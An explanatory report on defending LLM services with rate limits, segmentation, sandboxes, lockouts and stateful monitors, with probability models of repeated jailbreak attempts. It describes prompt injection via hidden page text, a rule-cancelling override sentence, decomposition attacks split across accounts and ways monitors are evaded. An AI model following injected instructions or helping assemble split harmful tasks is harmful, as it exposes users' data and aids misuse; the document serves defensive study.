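# Rate limits, query segmentation and sandboxing as security controls for LLM services

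## How an LLM service handles a request and where limits can be placed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the model predicts each token from all the text so far. Most people use an LLM through a service, such as a chatbot or an assistant in a mail program. Conventional software in the service checks who is asking, decides which text the model receives and carries out the actions the model proposes.

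An operator can use that surrounding software to defend the service without retraining the model, which often belongs to another company. A rate limit caps the requests, tokens or spending that one account or key may use in a given time. A context limit shows the model only the recent part of a conversation, or ends the conversation after a set number of turns. Query segmentation splits an input into parts by source or by how suspicious they seem, so that the service can mark, check, remove or process each part separately. An execution sandbox restricts the files, network and credentials available to code or tool calls that a model starts. Operators need these controls because their models take in untrusted text, which is any text that the operator did not write and cannot vouch for, whether a user typed it or the software fetched it from a page, file or tool.

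### One request, from account to action

Suppose an employee asks the assistant in her mail program to summarise a long email from a supplier. Her request arrives with a key or login session, and the service first checks that the account exists and may use the assistant. *Input threats*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends repeating this check at the gateway, in the application and at the model itself, so that one failure does not expose the model.

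The gateway is the server that all traffic to the model passes through. Rate limits and limits on the size of a single input belong here. So far the gateway has handled one short, ordinary sentence from a legitimate customer.

Next the application assembles the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once. Here it contains the operator's standing instructions, any earlier turns of the conversation, the employee's sentence and the full text of the email, which the application fetches from her mailbox. The application can apply context limits, query segmentation and any special treatment of encoded text at this stage because it still holds the pieces separately. It then joins them and passes the result to the model.

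The model generates a summary, and an output check can withhold it or remove sensitive details before the employee sees it. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023; version 2.0, January 2025), a guide for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), points out that a user can evade such filters by asking for the answer in an encoded form they do not recognise.

The output may also contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as entering a delivery date in the employee's calendar. The application decides whether to carry it out. Permissions, a confirmation button and the sandbox all apply at this step. The result of a tool call usually goes back into the context window and the model runs again, so one click by the employee can start many runs. For this reason, OWASP recommends separate caps on tool calls and outbound connections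 for agents (models that call tools in a loop), with tighter caps where the agent processes untrusted content.

The supplier's email enters at the third stage, after the employee's request has passed the account check and the gateway. The supplier has no account with the service and uses no quota of his own, so anything he hides in the email is handled as part of the employee's request.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

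A hidden sentence in the email can do harm because the model receives the operator's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's text as one stream of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this to an older problem with databases. An attacker could once type a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, into a form field and have the database execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine can never interpret the field's contents as a command. A language model has no such separate place for data. Headings, tags and warnings around the email are more tokens in the same stream, and they influence the model's prediction but do not determine it.

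Alt and colleagues illustrate this with an invented chatbot whose operator instructs it to produce only harmless and factually correct text. A user asks for an article claiming that domestic cats are dogs, and the chatbot refuses. When the user repeats the request and adds a sentence cancelling all earlier rules, the chatbot writes the article. The application puts the operator's rule and the user's sentence into the same prompt, and the model gives more weight to the later one.

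David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed in the way SQL injection can be. In his view, training a model to prioritize instructions over data, marking the data and detecting attacks can all make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. His argument is about whether prevention can be guaranteed, and only tests can show how often a particular model follows injected instructions.

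He advises relying more on deterministic safeguards, which are rules in ordinary code that hold whatever the model outputs. One such rule, which he takes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. While the supplier's email is in the context window, then, the assistant may do only what the operator would let the supplier do, which presumably excludes sending mail from the employee's account. This means the assistant cannot answer the supplier by itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) proposes whole architectures built on similar safeguards. Some include a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools and cannot decide what the system does next.

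### Four aims of attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the user holding the account, who sees each refusal and can reword the prompt and try again.

In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in untrusted text as if its operator or user had given them. The user is often the victim. Alt and colleagues describe a web page with white text on a white background that leads an assistant to ask for the reader's email address in its summary. They warn that the same technique could make an assistant with enough permissions send the victim's chat history from her own mailbox. They use the terms slightly differently from this report, so results under the same name may concern different attacks. They reserve "jailbreak" for defeating refusals trained into the model, and "prompt injection" also covers a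 user overriding the operator's written instructions, as in the example of the cats.

Someone can copy a model without asking it a forbidden question. In another of their examples, a person who wants to sell a cheap summarising service sends many texts to an existing model, collects the summaries and trains his own model on the pairs. Each request looks like the employee's. Querying a model in bulk to train another, against the provider's terms, is called a distillation campaign.

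The last aim is to run up the operator's costs. Operators commonly pay for computation by use, so an attacker can do this by sending many requests or a few very long inputs. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists this as "denial of wallet", alongside the older aim of making a service unavailable to others.

The table compares the controls on the four aims. Its entries are inferred from how each control works, not from test results. The last row covers stateful monitoring, which judges each request together with earlier ones.

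| Stage and control | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Copying the model | Running up costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Allows the operator to ban a user | Little effect: the account is the victim's | Links queries to an account | Links spending to a payer |
| Gateway: rate limit | Slows repeated tries | Little effect on a single poisoned email | Slows collection | Caps the bill |
| Context assembly: context limit | Removes earlier turns that prepared the request | Removes old injected text, but not the current email | Little effect | Shortens each input |
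| Context assembly: segmentation, treatment of encoded text | Exposes a suspect part to a check | Marks, isolates or removes outsiders' text | Little effect | Little effect |
| Output check | Can withhold the answer | Can catch leaked data | Little effect: the answers are ordinary | Little effect |
| Tool call: permissions, approval, sandbox | Limits actions, but not what the answer contains | Limits the damage | Little effect | Caps actions and their cost |
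| Across requests: stateful monitoring | Can reveal a series of variants | Can reveal failed tool calls | Can reveal systematic querying | Can reveal unusual volume |

No row covers all four columns well. The rate limit comes nearest, and its weak spot is the attack that needs only one try.

### How a rate limit counts

A common way to implement a rate limit is the token bucket. Its "tokens" are units of permission, not the tokens a language model processes, so they are called credits here. Each account has a bucket with a capacity *C*, the most credits it can hold, and a refill rate *r*, the credits it gains per minute. A bucket that holds *L* credits will hold min(*C*, *L* + *rt*) after *t* minutes without use. When a request arrives, the gateway checks whether the bucket holds enough credits for it. If so, the gateway subtracts the required credits and lets the request through. Otherwise,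 it rejects the request or makes it wait. An account can therefore use at most *C* + *rt* credits in any period of *t* minutes, which allows a burst of up to *C* credits but limits sustained use to *r* credits per minute.

Suppose a bucket holds ten credits and refills at one credit a minute, and each request uses one credit. An attacker who needs 10,000 tries can send ten at once and then one a minute, finishing after 9,990 minutes, or just under seven days. OWASP gives a similar example, in which 10,000 interactions at one a minute take about 167 hours, and suggests that such a delay may be enough if detection is active during that time. However, OWASP also estimates that attacks such as prompt injection may need only dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, and that a ready-made input sometimes works at once. The same bucket would delay 200 tries by only a little over three hours.

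Suppose the service instead deducts one credit per model token, with a capacity of 20,000 credits and a refill of 2,000 a minute. A short question and its answer use perhaps 500 tokens, so the attacker can send 40 at once and four a minute after that. His 10,000 tries now take about 42 hours instead of a week. Long inputs, however, are limited more tightly. Under the first bucket, a user could submit ten documents of 20,000 tokens in a burst and another every minute; under the second, he can submit one at first and another every ten minutes. A request limit therefore restricts the number of tries, which matters for jailbreaks, while a token limit restricts the bill, so an operator who worries about both needs both buckets.

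Token limits are harder to apply than request limits because the length of an answer is unknown until the model has written it. The *ai-rate-limiting* plugin for the Apache APISIX gateway takes its token counts from the model's response, and the operator can choose to count tokens in the prompt, in the answer or in total. It uses a fixed window, which is simpler than a bucket. In the documentation's example, the gateway allows 300 prompt tokens per 30-second window and, once they are used up, rejects further requests until the counter resets. A user who uses the whole allowance just before a reset can use it again just after, for a total of 600 tokens within a second or two. A bucket with a capacity of 300 and the same average rate would allow about 320 tokens in two seconds.

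### Measuring success and cost

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what he wants. If a tester makes 50 attempts on each of 20 tasks and succeeds exactly once on each of ten tasks, the rate is 1% by attempt and 50% by task. The rate by task is the relevant one for a service that lets an attacker try 50 times.

A service that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate has to be read alongside the false block rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that a control refuses. If an employee requests summaries of fifteen emails just before a meeting, she exceeds the ten-request bucket above, and the gateway refuses five of her legitimate requests. Even a low false block rate can block many legitimate requests on a busy service. Suppose a service receives a million legitimate requests and 100 attacks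 in a day, and a filter stops 90 of the attacks with a false block rate of 0.5%. The filter also refuses 5,000 legitimate requests, so fewer than 2% of the requests it refuses are attacks. For input filters, OWASP recommends testing on normal use first and setting the threshold where false positives remain acceptable.

### What the guidance recommends, and on what evidence

Official and industry bodies broadly agree on which controls to use. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* lists separating and marking untrusted content, minimal privileges and human approval for risky actions. In their work for the BSI, Alt and colleagues recommend much the same controls and add limits on the number of prompts. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency about joint guidance with the BSI, also emphasises limited access rights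 and human supervision of critical decisions. The American research organisation RAND lists the threats each control should mitigate and gives a short reason.

Few of these recommendations come with measurements, and the organizations disagree on what rate limits are for. RAND lists them as a control for resource exhaustion, denial of service and abuse of business functions, but not for model theft or prompt injection. OWASP calls them a primary control against many input attacks, including model copying, but concedes that they do nothing against an attack that works on the first try. The BSI guide says that its measure on limiting access, which combines prompt limits with user rights, reduces all of these risks, even the risk from instructions hidden by third parties.

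The first of four kinds of evidence is theory, which derives results from assumptions, as in the bucket calculation above. The results are only as good as the assumptions, and the seven-day figure no longer holds if the attacker opens a hundred accounts. The second is controlled experiments, which run the same attacks with and without a control to isolate its effect, but only on particular models and with attacks that the experimenters chose. A real attacker can study the defence and adapt, so a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of how he would fare.

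Outsiders can observe which limits commercial services set and how providers enforce them, but they can seldom tell whether the limits work, because they have no comparable service without them. Incident reports prove that a route of attack was open in practice, which no laboratory test can do. They cannot be used to calculate an attack success rate, because nobody reports attempts that failed unnoticed. The company that writes the report also usually decides what goes into it.

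## What probability says about limiting the number of attempts

How much a cap on attempts achieves depends on how fast an attacker's chance of success grows with each further try. In the simplest case, every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before. The attacker then fails *N* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so his chance of at least one success within *N* attempts is

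1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 4.8%, ten attempts give him a 39% chance and a hundred give him 99%. While *pN* is well below one, his chance is roughly *pN*, so halving the attempts roughly halves it. Once *pN* passes five or so, he almost always succeeds, and a cap at that level is hardly better than none. An operator can also add a filter instead of lowering the cap. A filter that stops a random two-thirds of otherwise successful attempts protects about as well as cutting *N* to a third.

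Both assumptions are doubtful. An attacker who learns from refusals raises *p*, so the formula understates his chances. Assuming that *p* is the same for every request makes the formula overstate them. Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time for half of all forbidden requests and never for the other half. Using the average of 5%, the formula predicts that a hundred attempts on each request will get the attacker answers to 99% of them, but he will get answers to only about half.

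### Requests that differ in difficulty

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into a method called SABER. They assume that each request has its own success probability per attempt, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution across requests. A Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, α and β, determine its shape, and its average is α/(α+β). A small α means many requests have a probability close to zero.

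Averaging (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution gives the share of requests that remain unanswered after *N* attempts each. The exact result is Γ(α+β)Γ(β+*N*) / [Γ(β)Γ(α+β+*N*)], where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large *N* it simplifies, and the attack success rate by task becomes approximately

1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · *N*^(−α)

If α = 0.5 and β = 10, a single attempt succeeds 4.8% of the time on average. The table uses the exact expression for these values because the approximation is inaccurate for small *N* (at one attempt, it gives a negative number).

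| Attempts per request | All requests equally hard | Beta model, α = 0.5, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 38.6% | 29.7% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 70.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 90.2% |

The curve flattens because the easy requests succeed early. In the Beta model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *N* failures is α/(α+β+*N*). This chance starts at 4.8% and falls to 0.45% after a hundred failures, since a request that has failed a hundred times is probably hard.

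An operator who cuts the allowance from 1,000 attempts to 100 therefore lowers the success rate from 90% to 70%, which triples the share of requests that stay unanswered. This is a real benefit, but the attacker still gets answers to most requests. If all requests were equally hard, the same cut would lower the success rate by less than one percentage point. To keep the rate below 10%, the operator would have to allow only two attempts.

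These figures apply to an attacker who wants an answer to a particular request. Another attacker may accept any forbidden answer, for instance because he only wants to embarrass the operator, and may try a different request each time. Feng and colleagues show that his chance of at least one success then follows the simple formula again, with the average *p*. That chance is 99% at a hundred attempts, so a cap hinders him much less.

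### How well the model predicts measured attacks

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse. They attacked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three automated methods, making 10,000 attempts per request. They used two automated judges to decide which attempts succeeded. For each of the twelve combinations of method, model and judge, they used a sample of 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

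Their preferred predictor estimates the share of requests still unanswered after *N* attempts by multiplying the share unanswered after the *n* sampled attempts by (*n*/*N*)^α. If 30% are left after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 9.5% should be left after 1,000. On average, the predictions missed the measured rate by 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's success rate in the sample as its true rate, missed by 12.04 points. It goes wrong on the hard requests because, if all 100 sampled attempts failed, it predicts that every later one will fail too.

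Based on the success rates measured with HarmBench's own judge, lowering the limit from 1,000 attempts per request to 200 would have reduced the success of random changes to the text against GPT-4.1-mini from 93% to 83%. The rate for ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, would have fallen from 75% to 67%. The rate for the third method, Jailbreak-R1, would have fallen only from nearly 100% to 99%, and it reaches 84% within 20 attempts.

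The ranking of attack methods also depends on the number of attempts. ADV-LLM succeeds more often than random text changes on the first attempt, but less often within fifteen attempts. An operator who tests a service with only one attempt per method may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

The effect of a cap depends on the parameter α. A tenfold cut in attempts multiplies the share of unanswered requests by about 10^α, as long as *N* stays large. (According to one sentence in the paper, a small α makes risk grow quickly, but the formula implies the opposite.) Nine of the twelve combinations passed a statistical check of the Beta assumption, and their α values ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. At 0.15, a tenfold cut raises the unanswered share by a factor of only 1.4. At 1.44 the factor is about 27, but then the average single attempt already succeeds about two times in three, so most requests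 would be answered before a cap took effect.

Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted values describe one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge. They did not test the most capable models because of the cost. The basic model also implies that an attacker who tries long enough gets every request answered. If he can never succeed with a share π of requests, perhaps because a filter always catches them, his success rate levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case.

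Researchers disagree about whether α stays constant as attempts accumulate. Biroli argues in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) that it rises, because there are fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution implies. He fitted a different statistical model to results from up to 100 variants of each of 400 requests, using two small open Qwen language models, and compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 attempts per request. His estimates of the share of requests left unanswered were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while estimates from the Beta distribution were off by 1.7 for one language model and nearly 2 for the other. The exponent he measured rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

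Most of Biroli's attempts added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a commercial service cannot do. His main automated judge also greatly overcounted successes. In a sample from one of the models, human reviewers found only 14% of the flagged answers harmful. But his predictions were still better than the Beta model's when he used a stricter judge.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose another shape, in which the power law eventually gives way to faster, exponential growth in success. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once only the hardest of 400 requests is left, the curve follows that request's (1 − *p*)^*N*.

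For an operator, the dispute matters mainly at large *N*. If Biroli is right, anyone who extrapolates from a hundred attempts with a fixed α will underestimate an attacker's success with ten thousand. This fits Feng and colleagues' observation that SABER underestimates success more often than it overestimates it.

### The same pattern in prompt injection tests

Tests of prompt injection on commercial models show a similar flattening. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found a success rate against that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If difficulty had been equal, the rate for a hundred attempts would have been 99%. The measured rates are close to the 5%, 30% and 70% in the worked example above.

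Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports tests in which an automated attack tool made 200 attempts in each scenario. In coding tasks, with the model's extended reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally difficult, at least one attempt would have been expected to succeed in about 27 of them.

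In tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, almost the same share of attempts succeeded, 0.54%, but all the successes occurred in one of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 200 attempts in that scenario must have worked. A cap of 50 attempts would have made almost no difference, because ten would have given the attacker a better than even chance in that scenario if attempts were independent, and even 200 failed in each of the others. The attacks had already been tuned on the same scenarios, so these figures don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

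A cap also cannot reduce the success rate below that of a single attempt. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, in tasks with a graphical interface and no safeguards, this rate was 17.8%, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In prompt injection, attackers don't use their own quota, like the supplier in the earlier example, so a cap on accounts hardly limits their number of attempts, *N*.

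### A rate is not a total

In all these formulas *N* is a total, but a rate limit only sets a pace. An attacker with *k* accounts, each of which allows *r* attempts a day, can make

*N* = *k* · *r* · *t*

attempts in *t* days. If *r* is 20, a single account reaches 100 attempts in five days and 1,000 in fifty. Halving *r* doubles these times, but an attacker who can wait still gets as many attempts as he wants. With ten accounts he needs half a day and five days.

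The token bucket described earlier is even weaker against an attacker with several accounts, because the attacker can use the full capacity of every account at once. An attacker with a hundred accounts and ten credits in each can make 1,000 attempts without waiting.

A rate limit alone therefore only delays an attack, and the delay is useful only if something happens in the meantime. If the operator notices the attack and closes the account, the rate limit determines how many attempts the attacker has made by then. Suppose this takes five days. At 20 attempts a day, the attacker has made 100 attempts, which means 70% success in the worked example. At two a day, he has made ten, which means 30%. A delay also helps if the operator updates the model or its filters before the attacker finishes, or if the answer loses its value quickly.

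The operator could instead set a lifetime limit on the number of requests from each account. Regular customers send many harmless requests, so they would soon exhaust any allowance small enough to hinder an attacker. Counting only attacks would avoid this, but the service would have to recognise them.

### Lockouts and costlier queries

A lockout does this imperfectly by counting the requests that a filter flags. The table below compares it with a rate limit and a price on each attempt.

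| Control | Attempts the attacker can make | What he needs to make more |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit of *r* attempts a day | *k* · *r* · *t* | Time or accounts |
| Lockout after *m* flags, with a filter that flags a share *d* of attempts | about *k* · *m*/*d* | Accounts |
| Price *c* per attempt, for an attacker with budget *B* | *B*/*c* | Money or computing power |

The lockout formula does not depend on time, *t*. If the service closes an account after three flags and its filter flags half of all attempts, the attacker gets about six attempts per account, however long he waits. He would need about 167 accounts to make 1,000 attempts, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to obtain and whether the service can link them. It also depends on the filter, because a lockout makes it harder to search for a working prompt but does not stop a prompt that the filter fails to recognise.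 Anthropic makes a related point about its own tests, in which the attacker can use every attempt the test allows. It says that outside the laboratory, repeated attempts make detection more likely.

False alarms limit how strict a lockout can be. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate requests and a customer sends 20 requests a day. She collects a false flag every ten days on average, so her third flag locks her out after about a month. The operator can let flags expire after a week, but then, if false flags occur independently, about 3% of such customers will still collect three in any given week. In practice, these lockouts will be concentrated among people whose work touches on sensitive subjects, such as nurses or security researchers. Expiry also turns the lockout into a slow rate limit, because an attacker can stop after two flags, wait a week and continue.

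*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an attack that defeated Anthropic's deployed safety classifiers with about 660,000 queries and $330, and OpenAI's with about 800,000 queries and $210. However, the testers used accounts exempt from the bans that repeated flags would probably have brought. Each query cost a small fraction of a cent, so an operator might also consider raising the price.

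An early proposal of this kind dealt with copying image classifiers, not language models. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the user's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer must find an ending that makes the string's hash (a fixed-length number produced by a standard way of scrambling text) start with a certain number of zero bits. For *z* zero bits this takes 2^*z* tries on average, so each additional bit doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

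The server adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle for each user. It estimates how much each answer reveals by running the query through several models trained on separate parts of the data, and takes more disagreement among them to mean that the answer reveals more. It adds up these estimates for each account and compares the total with the one expected for an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The puzzle gets harder as the gap between the two totals grows.

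In a test with handwritten digits, the puzzles increased the time for 10,000 ordinary queries from 74 to 84 seconds. An attacker who sent 10,000 unrelated photographs had to wait almost six hours instead of 74 seconds, but still obtained an accurate copy of the model. Another attacker, who had suitable images of digits, sent 8,000 of them and obtained a copy with 99.5% accuracy. The puzzles lengthened his querying only from 59 to 67 seconds because his queries looked like those of an ordinary user.

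The computation required for a query also depends on the account's history, so an attacker has a reason to spread his queries over several accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the requirement for each query independently in that case, but leave testing this for later. An operator of a language model would need a different measure of what an answer reveals, and would face the problem of the second attacker again in a distillation campaign.

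## What query history can reveal when users have several accounts

Lockouts and per-user puzzles track each account separately, so an attacker who opens another account starts with a clean record. He can also hide his goal by splitting a harmful task into parts and requesting each part from a different account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets and gave it small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

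### Why a filter cannot judge the parts one at a time

Suppose a model refuses to write a certain harmful program, but an attacker can build it from three ordinary functions, A, B and C, requested separately. Students and engineers ask for each of these functions every day. A filter that reads only the current request cannot distinguish the attacker's request for A from a student's, because the two may be identical word for word. If it refuses 30% of attackers' requests for A, it also refuses 30% of students' requests. A more accurate filter does not help, since the requests differ only in how the answer is used.

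The filter has no information showing that A, B and C all went to the same person. Stateful monitoring looks for this information in earlier requests, and its success depends on which of them it can connect to the current one. Brown and colleagues tested a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, on cyberattack tasks split into parts. It caught nearly every attack at a modest false alarm rate when all the parts appeared in one conversation, but only about 20% of attacks when the parts went to separate accounts.

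### Monitors that read one conversation

Even within one conversation, a monitor has to decide when to step in. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called TurnGate, which reads the conversation so far, the user's new question and the model's drafted but unsent answer. It is meant to block the first answer that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. If it blocks sooner, it may refuse innocent questions, and if it blocks later, the user already has the information. Training therefore penalizes TurnGate separately for missed attacks, premature blocks and blocks in harmless conversations.

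TurnGate reads the drafted answer because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on the reply. If the model gives only general guidance, the user may be no closer to their aim. A monitor that sees only the questions has to guess what the model will reply, so it will either refuse too often or miss the answer that gives the user what they need. Checking the draft makes the user wait longer for a reply.

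To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless ones use the same technical vocabulary, so the monitor cannot rely on alarming words. According to the paper, TurnGate detected harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors while seldom refusing harmless conversations, and this also held for other attack methods and models.

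Many monitors still time their alerts poorly. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), most monitors caught 78% to 96% of harmful split tasks with an auditing budget of 10%, which limits how much they may flag, but they often flagged preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The benchmark also includes conversations that begin like an attack but end with the model refusing, which prevents the harm. With most underlying models, the monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

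### Monitors that compare accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation cannot catch an attacker who uses a different account for each part. To find such attacks, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that compares conversations from different users. It works in several steps:

1. A small language model gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second program converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
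3. The monitor adds the request to the group of earlier requests with the most similar embeddings, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. If the request is itself suspicious, or if several moderately suspicious requests from other sessions have collected in the group, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse.

Comparing a request with group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and the monitor rarely reaches the last step. It added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

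Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks among harmless conversations from programming and web-browsing agents. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of false refusals. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one caught 55%, and both refused something in about 1.5% of the harmless conversations.

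In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false block rate of 1.47% blocks about 400 harmless ones. The detection figures are generous, since an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even a late one. On a measure that reflects the slowest detections, the new monitor reduced harmful steps before detection from about 37 to 25 in one comparison.

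The monitor also helped catch repeated jailbreak attempts, although it was not designed to. Six testers who knew exactly how it worked attacked successive versions for two months, producing more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variants of the same prompt, even after changing accounts, and the monitor flagged the attempts more often as these variants accumulated. Comparing accounts can therefore partly address a weakness of lockouts, which users can evade by opening new accounts. Brown and colleagues stress that the monitor does not solve the problem of distributed misuse, because an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the parts of a task can still get some of them through.

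Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, go further and assume that the service has no information about who sends a request. Their system, also called TwinGate, compares each request with earlier requests from all users, using two embeddings. The first captures the request's literal meaning. If it shows that someone has already sent nearly the same request, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, so popular harmless questions don't cause false alarms. The second captures the request's purpose. During training, the system learns to place parts of the same harmful task close together and harmless requests far from them. TwinGate blocks a request if its second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

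On tasks it had not seen in training, TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of split tasks, with a false block rate below 0.2%. In one test it interrupted the task at part 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. TwinGate cut the success rate of an automated attack from 99% to 9%. Even an attacker with a copy of the system's internal parameters succeeded 18% of the time, and further attempts barely helped. Failed attempts also stayed in the history, which made the next part easier to recognise.

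These are strong results for a system without account data. However, the harmless requests came from general collections of questions and programming tasks. Few of them would have been for the same things the attacker wanted, so we can learn little from the experiment about the student who needs function A.

### When nobody can see who combines the answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by *TwinGate*'s lead author, Bowen Sun, examines users with several accounts. It distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance because they share an account. An access coalition is the person or team that receives the answers and can combine them. One attacker with three unconnected accounts is a single coalition spread over three linkable groups, while a family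 that shares an account may be several coalitions in one group.

The service can combine query histories only for accounts it can link. Suppose three new accounts request functions A, B and C, one each. The accounts may belong to one attacker or to three students who have never met, and every request, time and account detail could be the same in both cases. A monitor would then have to make the same decisions in both. Allowing all three requests would let the attacker succeed but would do no harm if the users were students.

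Sun and colleagues prove that no calculation based on the same requests can remove this uncertainty. The service can use embeddings, suspicion scores and drafted answers to learn more about what a request provides, but they contain no information about who will combine the answers. TurnGate can therefore limit what an answer gives away by reading the draft, but it cannot connect one account to another.

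The best possible result would come from an ideal monitor that remembers every request, knows every linkable group exactly, has unlimited computing power and always recognises which part of which harmful task a request would supply. The question is how many legitimate requests even this monitor would have to refuse in order to stop attacks.

### The best trade-off for a single attempt

An attacker needs every part of his task, so the monitor can stop him by withholding just one. Withholding the part that the fewest legitimate users want causes the fewest false blocks. Suppose that ten legitimate requests are for A, 25 for B and 40 for C. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's request for A from the other ten, the monitor must refuse all eleven to guarantee that he doesn't get A, which causes ten false blocks.

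It can also refuse them only some of the time. If the monitor flips a weighted coin and withholds A with a probability of 20%, it causes two false blocks on average and the attacker succeeds 80% of the time. In general, the lowest achievable attack success rate is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

Here *B* is the average number of legitimate requests for these parts that the monitor refuses during one attack campaign. *D* is the number of legitimate requests for the least requested part of each harmful task, summed over all tasks. The example has one task, so *D* is 10, and *B* = 2 gives a success rate of 80%.

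No other rule does better, because we assume that the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the matching ones. The monitor must therefore refuse the ten legitimate requests for A, on average, with the same probability as the attacker's. We also assume that the attacker tries each part once, follows a fixed plan and has no other route to his goal, and that no two tasks share a part. Shared parts would help the monitor somewhat, since one refusal could then disrupt several tasks.

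The crucial assumption is that attack requests and legitimate ones are indistinguishable, but a monitor can use account history to tell them apart. Suppose all the legitimate requests for A come from a few long-standing accounts, while the attacker uses a new one. The monitor can then withhold A from new accounts and keep serving it to the long-standing ones.

Sun and colleagues calculated how much this matters for a collection of 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same parts. When the legitimate requests came from recognisable, recurring groups, the ideal monitor could stop every attack while refusing about 0.80% of legitimate requests. When each legitimate user also arrived as an unknown newcomer, it had to refuse 17.54% of legitimate requests to stop every attack. In that second case, if the monitor may refuse at most 1% of legitimate requests, the formula gives an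 attack success rate of 94%.

Real traffic presumably falls in between. Sun and colleagues drew 800 random groupings of the legitimate requests and limited false blocks to 1%. Under a simple rule that sometimes refuses newcomers, the median attack success rate was 80%, and for most groupings the rate was between 36% and 91%. Even in the favourable cases, most of the false blocks affect genuine new customers.

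### What another attempt changes

So far the attacker has accepted a refusal. If he can try each part up to *R* times, the monitor has to refuse every one of those attempts to withhold the part. It must also refuse a student each time she asks again, since it still cannot tell her from the attacker. The lowest achievable attack success rate becomes

max(0, 1 − β / (*d* [*R* − (*R* − 1)β]))

In this formula, β is the share of legitimate requests for these parts that the monitor refuses, counting repeated requests. *d* corresponds to *D* but is expressed as a share. It is the sum, over the tasks, of the share of legitimate users who want each task's least-wanted part. When *R* = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − β/*d*.

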